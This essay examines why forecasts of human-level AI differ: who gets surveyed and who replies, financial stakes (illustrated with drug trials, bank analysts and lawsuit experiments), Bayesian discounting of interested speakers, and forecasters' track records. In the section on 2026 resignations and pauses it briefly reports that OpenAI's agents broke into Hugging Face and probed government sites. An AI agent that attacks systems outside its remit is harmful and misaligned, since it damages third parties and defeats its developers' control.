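| Everyone | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2040 |

People who had chosen to attend a conference on AGI expected human-level AI ten years sooner than the most cited researchers did. They were also by far the most likely to reply, making up 20% of the people invited but 42% of those who answered. The median for the whole survey was 2040, the same as theirs, and other writers have often quoted that year as the opinion of AI experts in general. It would probably have been later if the Greek association's members had replied at the same rate as the AGI conference attendees.

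### Anthropic's staff and the American public

The largest published survey of staff at a leading AI company is *The AI Expectations Gap*, which Anthropic's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, published in October 2026. It compares the company's employees with American adults. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reported that 91% of staff expected AI to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults in August and weighted their answers to represent the country. Anthropic polled 1,334 employees itself over four days that month. Morning Consult surveyed another 7,613 adults in September, and the public's figure rose to 44%.

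Staff and the public largely agreed about present-day AI. About a quarter of each group thought current systems could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. Nine in ten staff thought AI would be able to do this in 2027, compared with 38% of the public. TecnoAndroid argues that if staff were more optimistic because they had seen better models, they should also rate today's AI more highly than the public does, but they don't.

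That argument is good but not conclusive. Staff who have used several generations of unreleased models know how quickly each improved on the last, and this could affect their view of 2027 but not of the present. The agreement may also be partly accidental. Someone who has never read a scientific paper might well overestimate how good AI is at writing one, and so give the same answer as an engineer who tests it every day.

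Anthropic also asked people how much of their own work AI would be able to do by 2030. The published figures for this question let readers narrow the comparison in steps.

| Group | Average share of their own work that AI could do by 2030 |
|---|---|
| All US workers | 28% |
| US workers in computing, engineering and science | 33% |
| Regular AI users in those jobs | 40% |
| Anthropic staff | 75% |

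Working in a technical job and using AI regularly account for 12 points, or about a quarter, of the 47-percentage-point gap between American workers and Anthropic's staff. The other 35 points must have other causes. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, an article on a Chinese technology site, mentions that staff have larger budgets for AI tools and often try models before release. Their jobs are also different. A chemist and a programmer at an AI company both count as technical workers, but AI can't yet do physical lab work such as pipetting. Some of the remaining gap may exist because Anthropic's staff are correctly describing how easy their work is to automate.

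Peter McCrory, the company's chief economist, similarly says that Anthropic is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, so changes there may show what is coming elsewhere. If that lead explained the whole gap, other workers' forecasts for 2030 should look like what Anthropic's staff would have forecast for mid-2028. That seems unlikely, given that nine in ten staff thought AI would be running its own scientific studies by the end of 2027.

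The forecasts for the economy are harder to take seriously. Anthropic's researchers calculated the growth in US output in 2030 implied by people's answers, and the median was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public. Output grew by 2.2% last year, less than half of even the public's figure, so it seems likely that few people in either group had thought much about economic growth. It is more believable that staff expect higher growth than the public does. Staff also expected higher unemployment, with most forecasting a rate above 12% in 2030, while most American workers expected no more than about 8%.

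The survey is limited as evidence about human-level AI because a system could make a Nobel-worthy discovery in biology and still be unable to run a company. Anthropic also compared its staff with the general public, not with AI researchers elsewhere. LEAP's experts, very few of whom work for the leading companies, also expected more progress than the public in 71% of forecasts. Part of the gap between 91% and 39% therefore reflects a difference in knowledge about AI. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in high expectations, and employees may not answer their employer's poll as freely as they would a stranger's.

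### Who enters the field, and who joins a company

Some of these differences between groups may come from selection, meaning that people with certain views are more likely to end up in a group or in a survey of it. Selection begins with the choice of career, because people rarely spend ten years on a technology they think will fail. AI researchers may therefore be more optimistic about AI than equally clever people who studied something else. Sarma and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of expert surveys.

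If AI researchers predict early dates largely because only enthusiasts enter the field, people who didn't choose AI as a career should give later dates. In LEAP, economists gave much the same forecasts as computer scientists, and superforecasters gave a slightly earlier year for AGI than the experts. This is a rough check, because an economist who agrees to answer questions about AI every month is probably more interested in it than most economists. Still, it gives little support to that explanation.

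The choice of employer probably matters more. A machine-learning graduate who expects human-level AI in 2029 has a strong reason to join one of the companies that may build it, while one who expects it in 2080 might prefer to work on medical imaging. After this self-selection, few firm doubters are left at Anthropic. For each of eight tasks in the company's survey, from routine emails to the Nobel-worthy discovery, between 19% and 40% of Americans said that AI would never manage it, compared with at most 2% of respondents at Anthropic.

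Working at an AI company may also change people's minds. Agreement among staff that timelines are short is evidence about AI if they came to that view because of what they saw after joining, but it is mostly evidence about recruitment if they already held it when they applied. A poll of current staff wouldn't distinguish between these explanations. A company could easily do so by polling new employees on their first day and again a year later.

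People also leave AI companies, including some who still expect rapid progress. LeCun, who thinks language models are the wrong approach, left Meta, while Coxon left Anthropic still expecting superhuman systems soon. Views about danger seem to influence who leaves at least as much as views about timing. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has said that he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risks, and Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI needs real government oversight, SMARTmania reports. It isn't clear whether departures make the remaining staff's average forecast for human-level AI earlier or later.

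### Who publishes

AI Impacts finds its respondents through their papers, so a researcher whose employer kept her results secret in 2023 wouldn't have been invited to the December 2024 survey. Portfolio reports that staff of the leading companies are probably under-represented for this reason.

This would make the combined forecast too late if company staff expect HLMI sooner, but the correction is probably small. Suppose that company staff make up 5% of the sample and ought to make up 15%. Suppose also that they give HLMI an average chance of 60% by the end of 2030, while everyone else gives 20%. These numbers are invented, and the staff's 60% is deliberately high. The combined chance is then

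0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 20% = 22%

in the existing sample and

0.15 × 60% + 0.85 × 20% = 26%

in the corrected one. For the combined chance to reach 50%, company staff would have to make up three quarters of the sample. Missing staff can't explain why the researchers' date is more than a decade later than the company heads'.

There is also no obviously correct share of respondents who should be company staff. A survey of the whole field should include them in proportion to their numbers. Someone who thinks only the few thousand people building the largest models really know what is happening would give company staff far more weight, but that would be a judgement about expertise, not a correction for bias.

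### Who answers

About 90% of the people AI Impacts invited in December 2024 didn't reply, and their views are unknown. If half of the respondents hold some view, the true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. Narrowing that range requires asking, for each possible share, how strongly the view would have to affect people's willingness to reply.

Suppose that 30% of researchers hold a view and that they answer 1.5 times as often as the rest. Their share of the replies is

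(0.30 × 1.5) / (0.30 × 1.5 + 0.70) = 0.45 / 1.15 ≈ 39%

So if people who hold a view are fairly strongly inclined to reply more often than others, 30% support can look like 39%. That error is noticeable but not large enough to turn a minority into a majority. Researchers who hold a view would have to answer three times as often as everyone else for 25% support to look like 50%. The overall response rate doesn't appear in the formula, so a survey with a 10% response rate can be more accurate than one with a 60% rate if everyone was equally likely to reply to the first but not to the second.

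Complaints about who answers AI surveys usually concern the results on risk rather than the predicted dates. Commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace 2024), a reader called lilly argued that researchers who aren't concerned about AI's risks may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently. The predicted dates could be skewed in a similar way, since people who find talk of human-level AI silly might not want to spend fifteen minutes predicting it.

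AI Impacts has made several checks, most of them on the 2023 survey:

- The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk.
- About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. Of those who answered at least one, 95% reached the end.
- Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe, 5%, as the whole sample.
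- When AI Impacts sent the 2022 invitation under different logos and affiliations, including that of an organisation well known for its concern about AI, it saw no systematic effect on response rates.

These are good reasons to think that worried researchers didn't dominate the survey, but they are less reassuring about the predicted dates. The invitation didn't mention extinction, but it did ask people to predict "the future of AI progress", and those who think such predictions are worthless may have declined to take part.

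The check most relevant to the dates compares respondents with non-respondents. AI Impacts looked up details such as gender and place of study for a large number of people who hadn't replied. Women replied at about 66% of the overall rate, so they made up about 10% of the people invited but under 7% of those who replied, which can't have changed the results much. People who had been undergraduates in Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate. They expected HLMI sooner, so correcting for this would make the forecast date slightly earlier. These differences in response rate are also far too small to produce a threefold effect, although people's opinions might affect whether they reply more than their gender or country does.

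The 10% response rate is about normal for a survey of this size. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. Another large survey of AI researchers, published in 2025, had a 4% response rate.

The best way to find out what non-respondents think is to get some of them to answer. AI Impacts tried a light version of this in 2024, with a link where people could say why they were declining. Only 12 of the almost 18,000 people who didn't take part used it, which is too few to learn much from. Two of the 12 said that one of their several reasons was to prevent what they thought such research would lead to.

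Müller and Bostrom tried harder to find out whether the people who didn't answer their survey held different views. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, had refused because he thought the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time, and they worried that others had stayed silent for similar reasons. So they picked 28 non-respondents at random, 17 from the most cited authors and 11 from the conference on philosophy and theory, and wrote to each personally to press for an answer. Three replied. The two highly cited authors expected human-level AI earlier than their group's median, and the person from the conference expected it somewhat later than that group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but they admitted that three replies were far too few for a firm conclusion. The 25 who still didn't answer may have included people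 who agreed with Dreyfus.

A better test, suggested by AI Impacts, would be to offer some people much more than $50. If a few hundred randomly chosen researchers were offered $500 each and most took part, their answers would show fairly directly what surveys miss when only the usual 10% respond. This would be expensive for one survey, but the cost would be very small compared with what is at stake in the decisions people base on these dates.

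Polls with open recruitment have a more serious problem, because there is no list of people who declined. The Cybernews poll of 103 researchers may have this problem. Playtech reports that only 3.9% of them thought AGI was impossible, while 21 of the 97 researchers (22%) in Gates's interviews said it would never come. Opinions have changed since 2022, but people who think AGI is impossible may also be unlikely to fill in an online questionnaire about it.

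### Whom the press quotes

Most people never read a survey of AI researchers, and instead hear from a few individuals in the news. In 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published filmed interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its organisers said the sample wasn't representative. They had approached people through their own contacts, those with something to say were the most likely to accept, and members of safety teams were over-represented. They had also filmed 22 interviews and at first published only these twelve. News outlets then picked the most alarming estimates from the twelve, such as Geoffrey Irving's estimate of about a 50% chance of human extinction.

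Reporters have good reasons to quote such people, who know a great deal and may be taking a risk by speaking. But each stage of selection makes the next group less typical. As in the example of unequal response rates, the effect can be calculated by multiplying odds. If 30% of AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2030, the odds of holding that view are 30 to 70. If holding it also makes a person 1.5 times as likely to join a leading company, then to agree to an interview, and then to appear in the finished article, the odds are multiplied by 1.5 three times, and about 59% of the researchers quoted would hold the view.

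| Stage | Share who expect human-level AI by 2030 |
|---|---|
| All researchers | 30% |
| Those who join a leading company | 39% |
| Those who also agree to an interview | 49% |
| Those whom the article quotes | 59% |

Readers of the article would conclude that most researchers expect human-level AI by 2030, even though nobody had lied and no single stage was very biased. An editor who wanted an article about an AI bubble and called the best-known sceptics could leave readers with the opposite impression. A quotation in the news shows that somebody holds a view, and perhaps why, but gives almost no evidence of how many of their colleagues agree.

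## What financial and other stakes do to a forecast

A financial stake can bias a forecast even when the forecaster is sincere. Suppose the head of an AI company tells investors that human-level AI is three years away. He might be lying because he owns shares in the company, and privately think it will take fifteen. Or he might believe what he says, but only because his shares have led him to spend a decade taking encouraging results seriously and finding excuses for discouraging ones.

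Critics who accuse company heads of hype usually mean that they are lying. Defenders often reply that the company heads are obviously sincere, which may well be true, but sincere people can still be biased. The difference between lying and bias matters mainly because making forecasters bet their own savings would improve a liar's forecast but not the forecast of someone who has wrongly convinced himself that human-level AI is near.

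People with a stake may also give early dates for reasons unrelated to money. Those who already expect human-level AI soon are more likely to join the companies building it, and insiders may know more. Nobody seems to have measured how much a financial stake by itself changes a person's AI timeline, so the best evidence comes from drug trials, share tips and lawsuits.

### Drug trials

Medicine has a great deal of evidence on how funding affects findings. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared trials funded by the maker of a drug or device with trials funded by others. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Company-funded trials were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times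 as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other trials found that the product worked, about 64% of the company-funded ones would.

The standard checks didn't show that the companies ran bad trials. The two kinds of trial did equally well on matters such as how doctors assigned patients to treatments, and company-funded trials did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. Cochrane concludes that there is an industry bias that these checks miss. A company could, for example, test its drug against a weak alternative. It could also mainly fund trials of drugs it has good reason to expect to work, in which case part of the difference wouldn't be bias.

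More recent trials show a similar pattern. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 92% of trials with only industry funding favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. All of these trials had some industry money, and favourable results may get cited more, so we can probably learn little from this comparison about trials in general.

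AI companies' measurements of their own progress closely resemble company-funded trials. One of Cochrane's smaller findings was that conclusions matched results less often in company-funded studies than in others (a ratio of 0.83). That seems like a reason to pay more attention to the figures in an AI company's report than to the summary, and to ask which figures the company left out.

The size of the sponsorship effect in drug trials doesn't carry over to AI forecasts. A trial has a protocol and a fixed outcome, which limit how far a sponsor can distort the result. A forecast of human-level AI has neither, so a stake might distort it more. The direction of the distortion is also less clear. A drug company wants its drug to work, but METR found that Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 had understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. That may have been an honest mistake,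 but a company could also have reasons to look less alarming to regulators than to investors.

### Share tips from banks with a client to please

When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank called the underwriter sets the price and finds buyers. The bank also employs analysts who tell investors what to buy, and it would rather they didn't criticise a client. Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, followed 391 American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. Analysts issued 214 "buy" recommendations on these companies in the first year. The table shows average returns relative to companies of similar size.

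| | Underwriter's own analysts | Other analysts |
|---|---|---|
| "Buy" recommendations | 112 | 102 |
| Return in the month before | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Return over the three days around the recommendation | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Return over the following year | −5.3% | +13.1% |

The underwriter had examined the company's books and talked to its managers, so its analysts should have known more than anyone else. Their tips still did 18 percentage points worse than other people's, so that knowledge didn't outweigh the conflict of interest. Lack of skill can't be the reason, because 12 of the 14 largest underwriters gave better tips on other banks' clients than on their own. Investors clearly didn't allow for enough of the bias. They seem to have allowed for some, since prices rose less when the tip came from the underwriter, although that difference could be due to chance.

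It is harder to say whether the analysts believed their own advice. They often recommended shares that had just fallen, which looks like an attempt to prop up a client. But an analyst who honestly thought a share was worth $18 might also think it a bargain at $14. A bank may also win the job because it thinks more highly of the company than other banks do. Michaely and Womack couldn't separate these explanations with their data, so they asked 26 finance professionals. Of these, 23 blamed the conflict of interest, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers, even though it reflected badly on their own trade. That is some evidence of deliberate bias, but it is weak because it rests on people's opinions about other people's motives.

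Spindler (2006), in *Conflict or Credibility*, defends the analysts with conflicts of interest. He argues that they credibly signaled good inside information to investors when companies could not easily state it themselves for fear of being sued. Some analysts may have done this, but investors who followed the underwriters' recommendations in 1990 and 1991 still lost out on average.

This is the most similar of the three fields to AI, because staff of AI companies also have inside information and a stake, and it weakens the argument that we should believe insiders because they know more. However, investors had no independent check on what the underwriters knew, whereas METR looked at Anthropic's internal data and largely agreed with the company's staff about the recent pace of progress. METR's check didn't cover when human-level AI will arrive, a question that leaves much more room for wishful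 thinking.

Somebody could run a version of the 14-bank test on AI companies by asking the head of each company to forecast both its own progress and its rivals'. If they all expect their own company to reach human-level AI first, at most one of them is right.

### Honest people on opposite sides of a lawsuit

Experiments can separate a stake from everything that usually comes with it, because the experimenter assigns stakes at random. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave 98 business students the same 27 pages from a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. They randomly made each student the plaintiff, who wanted $100,000, or the defendant. Before negotiating, the students guessed what a real judge who had read the same material awarded, and they earned money or marks for guessing well.

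The students on the plaintiff's side guessed on average $21,783 higher than those on the defendant's side, a gap of more than two-thirds of the $30,560 the judge had awarded. The students hadn't chosen their side and had no inside information, and a dishonest guess would have cost them money. They seem to have sincerely believed what suited them. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) say that such biases arise because people evaluate information selectively.

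Some of the students had to list the weaknesses of their own case before guessing. This cut the gap to $4,676, which is too small to distinguish from zero with so few pairs. Of these pairs, 96% settled out of court, compared with 65% of the others. In earlier experiments, telling people about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponent to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. Many people on both sides of the argument about AI seem to think the same way.

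The bias can also outlast the stake. Engel and Glöckner (2014), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, had participants act as prosecutor or defence counsel and then predict the court's ruling after they had stopped playing the role. They were still biased, despite a substantial reward for accuracy. So someone who leaves an AI company and sells their shares may not become neutral right away. An experiment of this kind can't show whether the effect wears off after a few months, or whether it is much stronger in someone who has done the job for years.

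These studies are good evidence that a stake can bias an honest forecast, and that paying for accuracy doesn't fix it. They don't show how many years a stake takes off an AI timeline. Company staff get regular feedback that the students didn't, such as failed training runs, and this may keep their forecasts more realistic. The studies' remedy is simple enough to be worth copying anyway. Interviewers who ask a company head for a date could also ask for the best reasons to expect a later one, and ask sceptics for the best reasons to expect an earlier one.

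### Who gains from which date

Almost everyone who speaks publicly about AI timelines gains something if people believe them.

| Who | What they may gain | Which way it pulls |
|---|---|---|
| Company heads, and staff with shares | A higher valuation, easier fundraising and hiring | Earlier with investors, perhaps later with regulators |
| Academics | Grants, students and reputation | Earlier or later, depending on what they work on |
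| Founders with a rival method | Investment in that method | Later for language models, earlier for their own approach |
| Authors and commentators | Readers, royalties and speaking fees | Towards the view they are known for |
| AI safety organisations | Donations and influence | Earlier |
| Competitive forecasters | Points and reputation | Earlier |

The companies have by far the largest financial stake. In September 2026 OpenAI was seeking to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). If talk of imminent AGI raised that valuation by 1%, shareholders would gain about $14 billion.

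Sceptics have stakes too. LeCun will find it easier to raise money for his new company if investors agree that language models are the wrong approach. This doesn't give him a reason to say that human-level AI is far away, since investors also like to hear that his own approach will get there soon. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *AI Snake Oil* (2024) and would find it embarrassing to change their minds after publishing a book with that title. A researcher who has spent twenty years on symbolic methods would find the success of neural networks similarly embarrassing, even if she has never made any money from her work.

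A whole profession can have a stake. The mathematician Klainerman (October 2026) argues in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that AI's recent proofs don't show that it can invent new concepts. He calls one colleague's prediction of superhuman AI mathematicians irresponsible, partly because it demoralises young people in the field. That may be a good reason to word the prediction carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the prediction is true. He also gives proper arguments, which can be judged on their merits.

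Even a stake worth little money can bias a forecast. The students in the lawsuit experiment were mostly competing for marks in a negotiation class, and that was enough to bias their predictions.

AI Impacts is the most disputed case of charitable funding. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that it has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both funders have links to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with limited resources and treats AI as a threat to human existence. Some researchers suspect that this influenced how the survey asked about extinction. Dietterich read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them because he thought many reflected the point of view of people who fear the worst. Some questions also required respondents to assume that HLMI would eventually exist. Tim van Erven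 of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments *against* AI causing extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think.

These complaints are about the questions on risk. If the funding had distorted the dates, it would probably have made them too early, yet AI Impacts publishes the very late dates for full automation next to those for HLMI. The funding is therefore a poor reason to throw out the dates, though it is a reason to read the questions carefully.

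### The reward for predicting early events

People who forecast for points also have a reason to favour early dates, even if they don't care about AI. Someone who says that human-level AI will arrive by 2035 could be proved right in any year before then, but can't be proved wrong until 2035 is over. If she would rather have credit now than in ten years, she has an incentive to exaggerate the chance that it will arrive by 2035.

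Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, work out by how much. Let *p* be the probability that she really gives to the event happening before the deadline, and *q* the part of *p* that falls early. Let *r* be the extra weight she puts on an early reward. In their two-period example, her best answer is then

G = (p + qr) / (1 + qr)

Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2035, including a 20% chance that it arrives in the first few years. If she values an early reward 25% more than a late one, *qr* is 0.05 and her best answer is 0.35/1.05, or about 33%. If she values it twice as much, *qr* is 0.2 and her best answer is about 42%. If she values both equally, *r* is zero and her best answer is the 30% she believes.

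To see whether real people behave like this, Hoga and Lehmann used data from Metaculus, a website where people earn reputation points for accurate forecasts. They compared 775 questions that had a fixed date, such as who would control the US Senate after an election, with 798 about events that could happen at any time before a deadline, such as the French president dissolving parliament. They looked at how the same 202 forecasters did on both kinds of question and adjusted for differences in topic.

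| True chance of the event | Average forecast, fixed date | Average forecast, could happen early |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32.9% | 36.4% |
| 70% | About 70% | About 79% |

The forecasters did well on events with a fixed date and overestimated the chances of those that could come early. The reason is less certain, since people may simply expect change to come sooner than it does, without thinking about points. Hoga and Lehmann reply that on a small set of questions about whether something would *not* happen, forecasts were too low, as their theory predicts. That rules out a habit of overrating whatever the question mentions, but expecting change too soon would produce the same pattern.

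For AI timelines, the size of the effect matters more than its cause, and it is modest. A forecast of 36% might deserve a cut of three or four points, which is far too little to explain a gap of more than a decade. The effect could be larger for distant events, as Hoga and Lehmann expect, but the typical forecast in their data had a horizon of only 118 days, and just 3% of the forecasts on events that could come early concerned AI. It also shouldn't affect everyone equally. Researchers who answer an AI Impacts survey get their $50 immediately and nobody scores them later, whereas a commentator who named 2028 on television would become famous if it came true.

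### How far to discount an interested speaker

A simple calculation shows how much a stake should matter to a listener. Say that human-level AI is "near" if it will arrive by the end of 2030, and that the listener gives this a 20% chance before hearing from anyone. A company head with a lot of shares then tells her that it is near. Suppose he would say so 90% of the time if it were near and 60% of the time if it weren't. All of these numbers are invented. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, her new probability is

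(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%

Now suppose she hears the same thing from a researcher without a stake, who would say "near" 60% of the time if it were near and 20% of the time if it weren't. Her probability rises to

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 43%

The same method works for a sceptic who has money in a rival approach. Suppose he says "not near" 90% of the time if human-level AI isn't near and 60% of the time if it is.

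| Speaker | Probability after "near" | Probability after "not near" |
|---|---|---|
| Company head with shares | 27% | 6% |
| Researcher without a stake | 43% | 11% |
| Sceptic with a rival company | 50% | 14% |

A statement is most informative when the speaker's stake made it unlikely. If the company head says that human-level AI isn't near, the listener's probability should drop to 6%, lower than if the neutral researcher had said it. If LeCun announced that language models would get there by 2030, that would be better evidence than the same announcement from almost anyone else. For the same reason, Zuckerberg's complaint about the slow progress of AI agents deserves attention, although he didn't give a date for human-level AI.

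The company head's prediction that human-level AI is near still raises the probability from 20% to 27%. Some people react to hype by becoming more confident that human-level AI is far off, but that would make sense only if company heads were more likely to say it was near when it wasn't than when it was.

The result depends on how often a speaker with a stake says human-level AI is near when it isn't. I assumed 60%, but nobody knows the true figure.

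If it were 85%, his statement would be almost uninformative, raising the probability only to 21%. If inside knowledge kept it down to 30%, his statement would be as informative as the neutral researcher's and would raise the probability to 43%. People who trust insiders and people who dismiss them are in effect disagreeing about this number. The arithmetic is the same whether the speaker is lying or sincerely mistaken.

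### Resignations, warnings and pauses in 2026

A statement against interest is a claim that harms the speaker's own interests if people believe it. Several people and companies in AI seemed to make such statements in 2026, in words or actions.

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September is the clearest case. NDTV reported that month that he left before his equity had vested, so he gave up shares as well as a salary. Klainerman writes that Coxon's thread on X drew more than 170 million views within days and that researchers at Anthropic backed his warning. An audience that large is useful to anyone who wants to write or campaign, but few people who resign could count on getting one. Given that and what he gave up, he very probably meant what he said.

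When someone gives something up to make a statement, that is good evidence of sincerity, but a sincere forecast can still be wrong. Coxon had worked at two of the companies whose staff expect the fastest progress, and the courtroom experiment suggests that people can keep the outlook of a role after they leave it. His warning was also mostly about danger rather than timing. Someone who thought human-level AI was fifteen years off could still reasonably resign over systems that nobody can control, though Coxon himself expects superhuman systems soon.

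How much a resignation tells us also depends on how many people could have resigned. Suppose that 5,000 people work at the leading companies, and that each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of leaving with a public warning in a given year if human-level AI isn't near, and a 3 in 5,000 chance if it is. The chance of at least one such resignation is then 63% if it isn't near and 95% if it is. Hearing that somebody has resigned should therefore raise a 20% probability that it is near only to about 27%, the same as hearing a company head say "near". Three or more resignations would be much stronger evidence. The chance of that many would be 8% if it isn't near and 58% if it is, so the probability would rise to 64%, provided that the people decided independently and didn't just follow the first one out.

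Amodei's call to slow down is harder to interpret. His September essay proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The evaluators were the only part Anthropic committed to without waiting for others, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). He may have risked frightening customers and inviting regulation because he thinks the danger is real or, read more cynically, he may have been advertising how powerful his product is and seeking a slowdown that would suit a company already near the front. Klainerman leans towards the cynical reading of such warnings generally. He finds it paradoxical that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction while building the technology, and he notes that OpenAI announced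 an AI solution to a famous mathematical problem on the same day as Coxon's warning.

Actions usually cost a company more money than essays do, so they can be better evidence of what it believes. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it paused training of its latest models after further incidents, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), and it then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Delaying a product in the middle of a fundraising round looks expensive, but OpenAI also had ordinary legal and commercial reasons to stop and fix the problem after its agents attacked somebody else's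 computers, and investors may not be put off by hearing that a model is "too powerful to release".

Whatever the motive, the pauses are weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. OpenAI would probably have paused after such incidents whether it was three years away or twenty. If the chance of a pause was 80% with human-level AI three years away and 60% with it twenty years away, the listener's estimate for the three-year case rises from 20% to 25%.

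Some further evidence would help to separate costly candour from self-serving alarm.

| What to check | Costly candour | Self-serving alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost | The speaker acts first, and alone if necessary | The speaker acts only if rivals do, or wants rules that hurt them more |
| Timing | Warnings also come when they are inconvenient | Warnings cluster around product launches and funding rounds |
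| Private behaviour | Internal plans match the public warning | Internal plans assume business as usual |
| Detail | The speaker gives dates and probabilities that could prove wrong | The speaker says nothing that anyone could check |

Coxon does well on the first of these checks, since he gave up his shares regardless of what anyone else did. The evaluators in Amodei's plan also pass, but the rest of the plan depends on other companies and governments. OpenAI acted alone, though only after its agents had caused trouble. We can't conclude much from the timing of OpenAI's actions, because the incidents, the pauses and the search for new investors all happened in the same weeks.

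Internal documents would be the most useful evidence. If they showed a company's board planning for human-level AI in 2028 while its chief executive publicly predicted the same date, that would largely rule out lying. The whole board could still have talked itself into the date, and the only way to find out is to compare such people's past predictions with what happened.

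## Whose forecasts have been right so far

By most definitions human-level AI hasn't arrived, so forecasters only have a track record on smaller things, such as test scores, a mathematics medal or the share of code that AI writes. Since 2022, published researchers and superforecasters have mostly underestimated progress on these questions, while company heads have overestimated how fast it would come. Some independent forecasters who expect human-level AI soon have come fairly close. It is much less clear that accuracy on these questions carries over to forecasts of human-level AI.

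### Early predictions

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". Two years later Marvin Minsky of MIT expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be largely solved "within a generation". Both were wrong by decades. Sceptics made mistakes too. Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers could not play competent chess and then lost to an MIT program in 1967, according to Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*.

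Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950, for *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To* (2012). More than a third of the predictions put its arrival 15 to 25 years after they were made. Experts' predictions followed much the same pattern as non-experts' predictions, and as predictions that had already failed.

Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* reports the philosopher Émile Torres's claim that AI experts' long-term predictions had been no more accurate than public opinion. Torres apparently had this study in mind, but it doesn't show that. Armstrong and Sotala's non-experts were people who had published a prediction, such as writers and journalists, not a sample of the public. Most of the predicted dates were also still in the future, so the study could compare how the two groups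 chose their dates but not how accurate those dates were. It does give good reason to distrust forecasts of a round "20 years", whether they come from experts or non-experts.

### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 30% of her 30% predictions come true, and likewise for other percentages. Suppose two forecasters, Dora and Emil, estimated the chance that AI would reach each of ten milestones within five years, and it reached three. Dora gave each milestone a 30% chance. Emil gave 60% to five of them, including the three that AI reached, and 0% to the others. Both were perfectly calibrated, but only Emil's forecast helped predict which milestones AI would reach.

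The Brier score captures this difference. It is the average of

(p − o)²

where *p* is the probability given and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Dora scores (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²)/10 = 0.21, and Emil scores (3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6²)/10 = 0.12.

A simple count of hits and misses is less informative. State of AI Report's *Predictions* lists 69 graded forecasts from a yearly review of the industry, of which 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. A 48% success rate would be excellent for long shots but poor for near-certainties, and the count doesn't show how likely each forecast seemed when it was made.

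### Published researchers

In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers forecast when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks. Levermore (2023) judged that 10 had become feasible by February 2023, compared with about 9 implied by the researchers' answers. Their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. The score would have been worse if their predicted timelines had been 1.5 times as long, or shorter by the same factor.

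Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, also graded the 2016 answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He counted six milestones that came earlier than the median forecast and six that came later or were overdue. Only one fell outside the researchers' 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't.

This was a good result, but Dora also scored 0.21, and anyone who had given all 32 tasks the same 30% chance would have scored about 0.215. So the researchers were right about the overall pace but showed only a little skill at predicting which tasks would come first. The evidence for that skill is that Levermore got a worse score of 0.31 when he shuffled their dates at random among the tasks. He also rounded their probabilities down, which made their forecasts look slightly worse than they were.

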